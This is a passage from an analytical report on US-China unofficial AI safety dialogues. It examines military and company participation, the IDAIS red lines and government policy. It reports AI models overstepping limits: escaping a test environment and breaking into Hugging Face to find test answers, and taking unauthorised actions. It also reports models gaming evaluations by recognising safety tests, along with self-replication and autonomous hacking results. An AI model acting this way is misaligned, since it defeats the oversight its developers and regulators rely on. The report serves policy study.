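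In one exercise, a weapon from one imaginary country killed a pilot from another because its algorithm malfunctioned. Participants realized that nobody would believe this was an accident unless the country responsible could show how carefully it had tested the weapon. The former official thought the exercise had persuaded the Chinese participants to go beyond broad principles. At another meeting, the same person recalled, a Chinese official suggested that a 75% safety level was enough and asked whether the harm would be "One dead American?" It may have been a joke. The story comes from one anonymous source, but it describes the sort of disagreement that a consensus statement would leave out. It also suggests that serving officials sometimes attended, unless the source used "official" loosely.

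Other security dialogues have had less military participation. In 2024 and 2025, the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue and CISS held four meetings between Chinese and European experts. Topics included what might happen if a military AI system misidentified a civilian ship. The participants included people from think tanks, international organisations, technology companies and universities. CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) recommends inviting defence and foreign policy representatives as observers, which suggests that few, if any, had attended. The China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue relied on former civilian officials. Its Chinese delegation in February 2025 included a former ambassador to Washington and a former deputy secretary-general of the State Council, according to Tencent News' *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully*.

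Chinese military researchers do meet foreigners to discuss AI. In July 2026 CISS hosted a seminar in Beijing on the risks of military AI (CISS 2026). People came from CICIR, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research and the Academy of Military Sciences, the Chinese armed forces' main research institute. CISS named no American institution among the participants. A military researcher may find it easier to get permission to meet UN staff in Beijing than to meet former Pentagon officials abroad.

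### Why serving officers stay away

Serving officers find it difficult to speak in a personal capacity. They normally need permission to discuss their work with people from a rival power, and if their superiors have approved what they may say, the other delegation will reasonably take it as a message from the armed forces. An officer who goes beyond what was approved risks their career in a way that a tenured professor doesn't.

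Secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle, because the people who know most about how a country uses AI in war or espionage are usually the least free to describe it. The Asia Society says the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and shares a director with the military's Cyber Command, is not a logical participant in the early stages of even the official AI talks. It also thinks cyber operations have become particularly sensitive because of revelations about Chinese operations against American infrastructure. Intelligence services may still follow the unofficial talks closely. Shanahan's anonymous colleague assumed that someone at every meeting had the job of collecting information on the Americans, and did not mind, because a report sent through intelligence channels would reach Beijing faster.

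American law restricts military contacts too. The National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2000 bars the Pentagon from authorising exchanges with the Chinese armed forces that would create a security risk by exposing certain subjects, including nuclear operations, surveillance and other advanced capabilities. That list would cover much of military AI. The law doesn't ban all contact, and it doesn't apply to retired officers who travel as private citizens, but it gives officials an easy reason to refuse a serving officer's trip.

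Military contacts also depend on relations between the two governments. In August 2022 China cancelled several military channels after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping did not agree to restore high-level military communication until November 2023. Less than two months earlier, Kahl and Zhu were both in Milan for the eighth round of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue (CISS 2023). A former Pentagon official and a researcher from a Chinese military university could therefore discuss drone swarms while their governments' military talks were largely suspended.

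Some Chinese participants would rather not press for more military involvement yet. Xiao Qian and Zhu Rongsheng wrote in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that consensus might be more feasible on governing AI in society than on military security. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun advises the governments to deepen principles they have already accepted before attempting substantive military dialogue. He suggests that scholars and retired officers continue the discussion in the meantime.

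### How far retired officers can stand in

Retired officers know how armed forces test weapons, investigate accidents and behave in a crisis, so they can tell professors when a proposal would not work in a real command. Some can also take ideas from the talks back to the military. The American team in the Thailand talks met Pentagon officials beforehand and planned to meet them again afterwards. Shanahan's colleague described debriefing old colleagues "over a beer", and hoped the Chinese participants did something similar.

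Retired officers' knowledge goes out of date, however. Shanahan joined the talks around 2020, just after he retired, and armed forces have had years since then to adopt systems he never oversaw. His understanding of how the Pentagon tests equipment will be less out of date than his knowledge of what it now uses. Retired officers who learn about newer systems from former colleagues may not be free to discuss them.

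Their access can disappear too. When Kahl attended the Milan round, the administration he had served was still in office, so he would have scored 3 on the scale of distance from power. After Donald Trump's return, he would score 4. On the Chinese side, Lyu Jinghua retired from the armed forces as a colonel in 2016, after working on US–China defence relations at the Academy of Military Science. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Jinghua Lyu* shows that Lyu joined the Centre's staff in 2021. Lyu's military background is useful to an organiser, but a checker should still record Lyu as a member of the organisers' staff.

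The test for prior agreement applies to retired officers as much as to computer scientists, because a military career does not make someone a sceptic. Shanahan said that he understood the doubts about these talks but believed "we ought to try", and a retired general who thought them pointless would probably turn down the invitation. Allen wrote in 2020 that national security technology experts in the two countries agreed more than they disagreed about AI's risks. He may well have been right, but he was speaking from dialogues he had helped to lead.

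### Which conclusions depend on serving officers

The absence of security agencies matters most when a proposal would stop them from doing something they value. For example, the digital economy dialogue recommended against cyberattacks on AI data centres and critical infrastructure. Even if Dennis Blair supported this, we would still know little about whether the NSA or the Ministry of State Security would give up access to a network that might be useful in a war.

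The cyber capability thresholds in the IDAIS London statement have a related problem. According to the Asia Society, the American executive order of June 2026 set up a secret benchmark for identifying models with advanced cyber capabilities, because a public threshold might reveal too much about the country's own operations. Scientists who argue that governments should agree on a threshold therefore can't find out whether the one they have in mind resembles the American one, and anyone who knew couldn't tell them.

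Limits on military AI are also hard to check. In a response to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Kahl explains that the same software may run on civilian and military networks, and that an outsider can seldom tell whether a particular drone or satellite uses AI. Inspectors who looked closely enough to find out might learn military secrets. A group without serving officers can point out this problem, but it can't decide how much access either military would tolerate.

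Kahl's proposals differ in how much they depend on people who were absent from the talks. Scholars and retired officers could draft a shared list of the ways military AI fails. They could also propose that each side announce drone swarm exercises in advance, or require a human to authorise any use of weapons when their ships and aircraft meet in peacetime. But only serving commanders could say whether their forces would comply. Kahl also suggests expanding the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons to include a promise not to use AI to interfere with the other side's nuclear command systems. Military and intelligence services would then have to give up a possible advantage that they could use without being easily detected. Unofficial support for that promise is therefore very weak evidence that either state would keep it.

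The absence of soldiers and intelligence officers matters little for other conclusions. Researchers don't need the military's help to check whether AI systems deceive their developers. The glossary is useful if it helps each side understand what the other means, even when neither army has adopted its definitions. Screening orders for synthetic genetic material is mainly a job for the firms that sell it and for civilian regulators. The Asia Society also expects the governments to find biological and nuclear misuse easier to discuss than cyber operations, because neither wants third parties to acquire biological or nuclear capabilities.

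*Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, also lists a bilateral dialogue on military uses of AI separately from Track 1.5 and Track II dialogues with industry and technical experts. When proposals are about how developers should test and release civilian models, it usually matters more whether AI companies took part than whether armed forces did.

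## Checking whether the companies are bound

Companies decide which models to train and release, so a proposed limit on civilian AI has little effect until it changes what they do. A company's name on a list of signatories usually records only where one person works, so it doesn't show that the company has changed what it does.

The spreadsheet should therefore distinguish four situations. An employee may sign as a private person, which leaves the employer free to ignore the text. An executive may also sign as a private person but have the power to carry out some of what the text proposes. A company may adopt a policy, which its staff follow until management changes it. A law may compel the company to act, whether or not its management agrees.

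### Company signatories at IDAIS

Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Beijing red lines and is the clearest case of a frontier developer's executive on the archived IDAIS lists. Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, signed too, but a head of research rarely decides when a product goes on sale. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed in Venice, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun, signed in Shanghai. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed at both of those meetings. His printed title, "Member of Technical Staff", is little guide to his seniority, so he is best counted as an employee rather than an executive.

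Judging by the signatories' listed posts, nobody employed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or xAI signed any of the four statements. Dan Hendrycks, who signed in Shanghai, advised xAI, but his main post was at the Center for AI Safety. Nobody from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent or Huawei signed either. The only signatory linked to Baidu was its former president, Ya-Qin Zhang.

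Some company heads heard the proposals without signing them. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) names Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese developer 01.AI, among those who met the scientists on the second day in Beijing, after the text was finished.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) records who at eight AI developers signed the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. Six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI had signed, but none of those companies' leaders had. The Institute found no signatures at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. Zhipu's Zhang Peng was the only leader of any of the eight to sign. He may be more worried than his competitors, but Zhipu also has less to lose, because such a ban would stop the leading American companies first.

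American executives, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, have been more willing to sign requests addressed to the government. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that signers of the July 2026 letter on automated AI development asked Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need. They didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Experts told Nolan that no company could credibly slow down alone, because less cautious competitors would gain.

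*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list saved on the day of publication, shows 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The other 18 worked elsewhere, so very few can have come from Chinese companies. Of the 1,134 signatories, 267 withheld their names, so they were very unlikely to be speaking for their employers.

### Private talks in Geneva

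American companies began private talks with Chinese experts before IDAIS first met. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, a Canadian developer, met representatives of Tsinghua University and other Chinese state-backed institutions in July and October 2023, according to Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging* (2024). The Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation, led the talks. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*. Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not attend, according to DailyAI.

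The companies sent scientists and policy experts, who told the Financial Times that the talks let both sides discuss the risks and encourage investment in safety research (Il Sole 24 Ore). All these accounts seem to be based on the Financial Times report, so they count as one source. They mention no joint statement, so outsiders have nothing to compare the companies' later conduct with.

Neither the Geneva meeting nor the IDAIS meeting in Beijing could show whether American and Chinese competitors would accept the same limit, because the first included American companies but no Chinese competitors, and the second included Chinese companies but no American competitors. Employees of companies from both countries took part in the 2026 conference in Singapore, but they were choosing research priorities rather than agreeing to limits.

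Competitors agree on some narrower things. In September 2024, Ant Group, Tencent and Baidu joined Microsoft, Google and Meta in announcing security standards for language models. GZERO Media's *American and Chinese companies set new standards* describes these as protection against data leaks and tampering, which a company would want even if its competitors ignored the standards. Relations were worse by April 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to catch Chinese competitors that extracted results from their models.

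The leading companies also need unofficial dialogues less than scientists do. In June 2026 France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, among others, to a working lunch with the G7 leaders, according to Brookings. Executives who can speak to national leaders directly have little reason to spend three days drafting a statement that asks those leaders to act.

### The red lines and what developers did

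The Beijing signatories addressed their red lines mainly to governments. In a news report that Today in the Markets reposted, Yoshua Bengio described them as lines "that governments around the world should impose". The lines therefore bind a developer only if its own policy or a law contains the same limits. But the signatories also wanted developers to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines.

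The wording of each red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) affects whether a laboratory test can show that the line has been crossed. The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception limit what a system is able to do, so a convincing test is enough. The line on power seeking limits what a system does, and the line on weapons limits how much a system can add to people's abilities.

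**Autonomous replication or improvement.** This red line would forbid any system that could copy or improve itself, or build others at least as capable, without people's explicit approval and help. The models that copied themselves in Pan Xudong's tests at Fudan came from Meta and Alibaba. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reported that none of the models the lab had tested crossed a red line, including the one for self-replication. Both results could be right, because copying files on a machine prepared by researchers is much easier than surviving on the open internet. Neither Meta nor Alibaba could have recalled its model, because anyone could download it.

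Developers are deliberately moving towards the other half of this line. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code contributed to its own systems, and said that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development (Quartz (2026)). On 10 November it told investors that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. It based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic had written the day before that it didn't think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

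In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's first securities filing to mean that its core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. This does not cross the Beijing line as long as Anthropic's staff approve and assist. The exception for human approval covers almost everything a company is likely to do on purpose, including things many signatories presumably fear.

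Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that make up the model. He calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

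Anthropic took these steps at some disadvantage to itself, and no law required them. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

**Power seeking.** No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence", but the signatories didn't define "unduly". In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the test they were taking. This could count as power seeking, because the models gained access that nobody had given them, or as elaborate cheating. Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* that OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model and paused training for two weeks. The other model,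 GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the market.

Anthropic paused the training of some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams, and each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). These pauses are the best evidence that developers will stop when something goes wrong, but both companies paused after the incidents and decided for themselves when to resume.

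No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. In 2025, several companies released models with stronger safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures (techUK's *The release of the International AI Safety Report 2026*).

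Adding safeguards was sensible, but it fell short of what the Beijing signatories expected, which was for a developer to show that a model would not cross the line. The companies could not show that the models lacked the dangerous ability, so they relied on safeguards to keep people from using it. The signatories in London later called model-level safeguards "fragile and routinely bypassed", particularly for models that anyone can download (Tsinghua AIR). Specialised tools are even less protected. In a survey that techUK cites, only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

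**Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm. The evidence is strongest here, because a government body has run the tests. Britain's AI Security Institute had several OpenAI models attack its hardest simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

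The result shows that the models have much of the ability that the Beijing signatories wanted to rule out. But the institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, so the test doesn't establish that a customer could attack a real company with the public version. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

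OpenAI had given both models its highest cyber rating, "Critical", and the institute thinks its results support that rating. In July, Nolan described "critical" as the level at which OpenAI had pledged to pause development until it could build better controls. OpenAI has released a version of GPT-6.2 Astra to the public, so it evidently considers its controls good enough, and the pledge gives outsiders no way to overrule that judgement.

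**Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines. This is the hardest line to check, because a system that crossed it would make tests of the other four unreliable. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models were learning to distinguish safety tests from ordinary use. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be, though this ability falls short of consistent deception.

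Anthropic's main response is to let outside evaluators work inside the company. According to Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants the law to require other developers to do the same and to give evaluators access like an employee's. Evaluators who see a model's daily work are more likely to notice if it behaves differently when it doesn't expect a test.

Some of these cases don't fit a simple division between tests and real use. The models attacked Hugging Face, a real company, during a test. Anthropic's incidents also involved models running without their usual cyber safeguards as part of a test. The spreadsheet should record whether a model crossed a line inside a sealed test, during a test that affected outsiders, or while a customer was using it.

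### Promises to governments

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, two months after the Beijing meeting, 16 companies made voluntary safety commitments. Four more joined later. The companies promised to publish frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025, setting thresholds beyond which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

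The following month, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the independent evaluator METR, listed 12 companies with such frameworks. None of the three Chinese developers that had made the Seoul commitments was on the list. One of the three was Zhipu, whose chief executive had signed in Beijing and whose chief scientist had signed in Venice. Zhipu may have published a framework since then.

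In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed China's own voluntary commitments, drawn up by the country's AI Industry Alliance, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025). Two people with leading roles in that alliance, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai in July 2025. Both work for CAICT, so they are not included in a count of company employees, but they may have more influence over what Chinese developers promise than a single company's co-founder.

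Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Mowshowitz got the impression from Anthropic's filing that it would slow development only if the rest of the industry did too. A month later the company delayed its own training run, so it may do more than he expected. Still, if companies set their limits based on what their competitors do, the least careful developer has some influence over everyone's safeguards, and that developer may never have attended a dialogue.

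The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary too. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

### Laws that bind developers

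Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) covers all three, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois audits in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). China's main rules for generative AI are older than these state laws.

| Law | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days |
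| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |
| China's interim measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Assess and register certain services before offering them to the public |

SB 53 legally requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which was previously voluntary. But each company still writes its own framework and may change it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

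California's definition of catastrophic risk is close to several of the Beijing lines. It covers expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape their developer's control. The law mainly requires a company to explain how it handles such risks, rather than to keep its models below a fixed limit.

Under SB 53, developers must report a model that deceives them to defeat their controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might therefore not count, unless the models had also deceived their developer.

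Amodei once defended SB 53 and the RAISE Act as the right place to start, because transparency would give lawmakers the evidence they need for stricter rules. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* replied that this was too slow if powerful AI was only a year or two away, as Amodei believed. In his November essay, he asks for much more, including compulsory testing and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself.

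China's interim measures don't apply to systems that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public, so they leave out the stage at which a model might improve itself or escape from a test. Xi Jinping has called for measures to "forestall loss of control", as MIRI recorded, but a speech doesn't require developers to do anything specific. The gap may matter less than it would in California, because Chinese officials have many informal ways to pressure companies.

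In the summer of 2026, the strongest limits on American developers came from export controls. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with them, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Nolan's July report. Nolan describes these restrictions as having few rules and little transparency. The thresholds proposed in London would also delay some releases, but under agreed legal rules.

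### Whether any rule came from a scientists' statement

The main company frameworks are older than the red lines. Anthropic published its first one in September 2023, a month before the Oxford meeting, and OpenAI followed that December. The scientists who signed the Venice statement wrote that their proposal built on voluntary commitments "such as responsible scaling policies", the type of framework that Anthropic had introduced (AGORA). The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* likewise wanted governments to build on companies' voluntary commitments and enforce them.

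Some legal duties resemble the Oxford statement more closely. Its signatories wanted developers to undergo independent audits and to share their risk assessments and risk management policies with the authorities, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Illinois will require audits, and California requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. But audits are standard in many industries, so legislators could easily have thought of them without reading the scientists' statement.

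California's SB 53 drew on a 2025 report from an expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom had convened. One of the group's three leaders, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of the state's supreme court, had signed the Venice statement. He may have carried ideas from the statement to the report, or he may have been invited to work on both because he already knew the subject.

The closest match in a developer's own rules comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which both builds and tests models. It sorts test results using red lines and "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings. The Venice signatories, who included two of the laboratory's researchers, had already proposed early-warning thresholds, so their proposal could plausibly have influenced the laboratory's rules. But nobody yet knows whether the laboratory would hold back a model because of these rules, since no model in its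 2025 tests crossed a red line.

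## Comparing the statements with government policy

A consensus statement usually contains several requests, and a government can accept one while refusing another. The checker therefore needs a new table with a row for each request and a column for each government. Each cell records whether the government has endorsed, ignored or rejected the request. "Ignored" should mean that a proper search found no stated position, because governments seldom announce that they have no view.

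Each mark has beside it the official text that supports it and the date of that text. A law or a budget is better evidence than a leader's speech, and a speech is better than a declaration that dozens of other countries also signed. Remarks by people who attend the dialogues don't count as government policy, even if those people advise the government, but the two are easy to confuse. Of the twelve entries in the MIRI memo on promising signals from China, seven quote Chinese leaders, diplomats and ministries, or texts that China has endorsed. The other five quote CnAISDA or scholars who take part in the dialogues, so using those five to test IDAIS against Chinese policy would partly be comparing IDAIS with itself.

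### The Shanghai requests

The IDAIS summary of the July 2025 Shanghai statement lists three requests: mandatory safety assurance from developers, verifiable global red lines with an international body behind them, and research into systems that are safe by design. The first two each combine proposals that a government could judge separately. A government may want developers to test their models without wanting a law that requires it, and it may like global red lines without wanting foreigners to check compliance.

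The earlier Venice statement explains more clearly what the scientists meant by an international body. In the text that AGORA reproduces, developers would have to show their own authorities that their systems will not cross red lines. The body could eventually help to enforce this, for example by making market access depend on compliance. A government that supports only "international cooperation" has endorsed much less.

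The marks in the table below describe national policy at the end of September 2026, unless the table gives an earlier date. They exclude American state laws on frontier AI, which should have a separate column.

| Request | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test and monitor advanced models | Endorsed, mainly for security risks | Endorsed | Endorsed, mainly for content |
| Make this a legal duty | Rejected | Promised in 2024, with no bill by the end of 2025 | Endorsed for services offered to the public |
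| Agree global red lines | Ignored | Endorsed work on shared thresholds in 2024 | Ignored, beyond general calls for human control |
| Create an international body that can verify them | Rejected | Ignored | Endorsed a body, but not verification |
| Fund research into safe design | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |

The red lines row leaves out the agreements between American and Chinese presidents on human control of nuclear weapons and military decisions. Those agreements limit how armed forces use AI, while the Shanghai signatories wanted limits on what AI systems themselves do.

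All three governments accept that somebody should test advanced models and fund safety research, which are also the requests that are easiest for a government to meet. None has accepted red lines that outsiders could verify.

### The United States

The Shanghai statement came at a bad time to try to persuade Washington. In February 2025 the United States had declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, where Vice President JD Vance said, "The AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety." In June the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI. On 23 July, the second day of the Shanghai meeting, Donald Trump presented his AI Action Plan.

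The plan's first part was about removing rules. It recommended that agencies identify regulations that hinder AI, revise or repeal burdensome ones, and check whether state laws interfered with the plan's aims, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had already told Congress that he wanted American AI to become the world's default.

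But the plan also recommended government research into AI control, robustness and interpretability (working out why a model behaves as it does), and it gave CAISI a role in testing frontier models for national security risks. Despite its deregulatory side, the plan therefore supported two of the Shanghai requests. The match on research is approximate, because the Shanghai signatories wanted systems that are safe from the start, while much interpretability research examines existing systems. Similar phrases can also mislead. When an American cybersecurity agency wrote in 2023 that AI must be "secure by design", it meant that products should resist hackers.

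The United States has explicitly rejected the idea of the international body. Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that it rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. He took the same position at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where his subjects included "the rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

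The United States and China were nevertheless among 86 countries that endorsed the summit's declaration in favour of secure and trustworthy AI. The declaration contained no concrete commitments, as Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported, so the US government could sign it without changing its position on global governance. Joint endorsement of such a text should not change any mark in the table.

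American policy moved partway back in 2026. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI examine their models before release (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026). On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, after abruptly postponing a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). The lawyers Austin and Barsky (2026) called the order a notable shift for an administration that had championed "a nearly hands-off approach".

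*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) orders agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The American column therefore has "endorsed" in its first row and "rejected" in its second.

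Brookings objects that the order does not directly mention testing and gives no purpose for the 30 days beyond determining whether a model is covered. The objection is slightly too strong, since measuring a model's cyber capabilities is a kind of test. But the order does not address whether a model deceives its developers, which was the subject of the Shanghai statement. It is also unclear whether the new process will connect with CAISI's evaluations or run separately.

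Outsiders can't find out these details because the government has kept the voluntary framework confidential. In September a group of advocates asked Trump to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September covered more than cyber capabilities. It includes audits, internal controls and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, and he backed the rapid construction of data centres at the signing (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

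*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. However, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation. If it does, the word "rejected" in the second row will be out of date.

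### Britain

Britain also refused to sign the Paris declaration, for a different reason. Its government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't adequately address the harder questions of national security. Finding a declaration too vague is not the same as rejecting AI safety, so the checker should read a government's explanation before counting a missing signature as a rejection.

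Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Politico's headline was "Britain dances to JD Vance's tune as it renames AI institute". The government said the institute would focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed the institute's work, but the remaining risks were mostly those covered by IDAIS statements. The institute still tests the most capable American models, and in July 2025, within a week of the Shanghai meeting, it launched a fund of about £15 million for alignment research.

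The new name of the agency in Washington was also a poor guide to what the agency did afterwards. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) thought the most notable American change up to then was in framing, since officials now avoided the word "safety". They expected the United States to continue its approach to technical standards, export controls and talks with China. They wrote before the Action Plan and Kratsios's speech to the Security Council, and would probably find less continuity now.

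Britain has done least on the legal duty. In July 2024 the new Labour government said it would look for suitable legislation to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Britain's mark for red lines is also weak. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Britain, the United States and other governments, but not China, agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks. Britain signed in the last weeks of a Conservative government, so its signature isn't good evidence of what Labour would sign today.

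Britain and the United States also helped found an international network of government testing institutes in November 2024. The network compares methods, but it can't verify that anyone keeps their promises.

### What Western scientists still want from their governments

Western scientists and their governments now agree most closely on cyberattacks. The IDAIS London statement of April 2026 asked states to recognise AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat and commit to preventing them together (Tsinghua IIIS). Two months later, the American government began developing its own threshold for dangerous cyber capability. The statement's signatories and the government both want someone to examine models with this capability before the public can use them.

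The London signatories and the US government differ over what should happen next. The signatories wanted a shared, legally binding threshold, but the US government sets its own threshold, keeps it secret and lets developers decline the examination. A scientist who signed in London could welcome the June order and still think it left most of the request unmet.

The gap is wider on loss of control. In July 2026 the *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) asked governments not to permit "fully-automated recursive self-improvement" unless someone could monitor the systems and halt them if necessary. It would also make developers liable if their models broke the developers' own published principles. The June order contains neither rule. It covers cyber capabilities, so a model that improved itself without being unusually good at hacking would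 fall outside it.

When Western and Chinese scientists sign the same statement, the Western signatories are usually asking for more than their own governments have offered. Their signatures are more like a request to those governments than an indication of what the American or British position will be.

### What Beijing means by control

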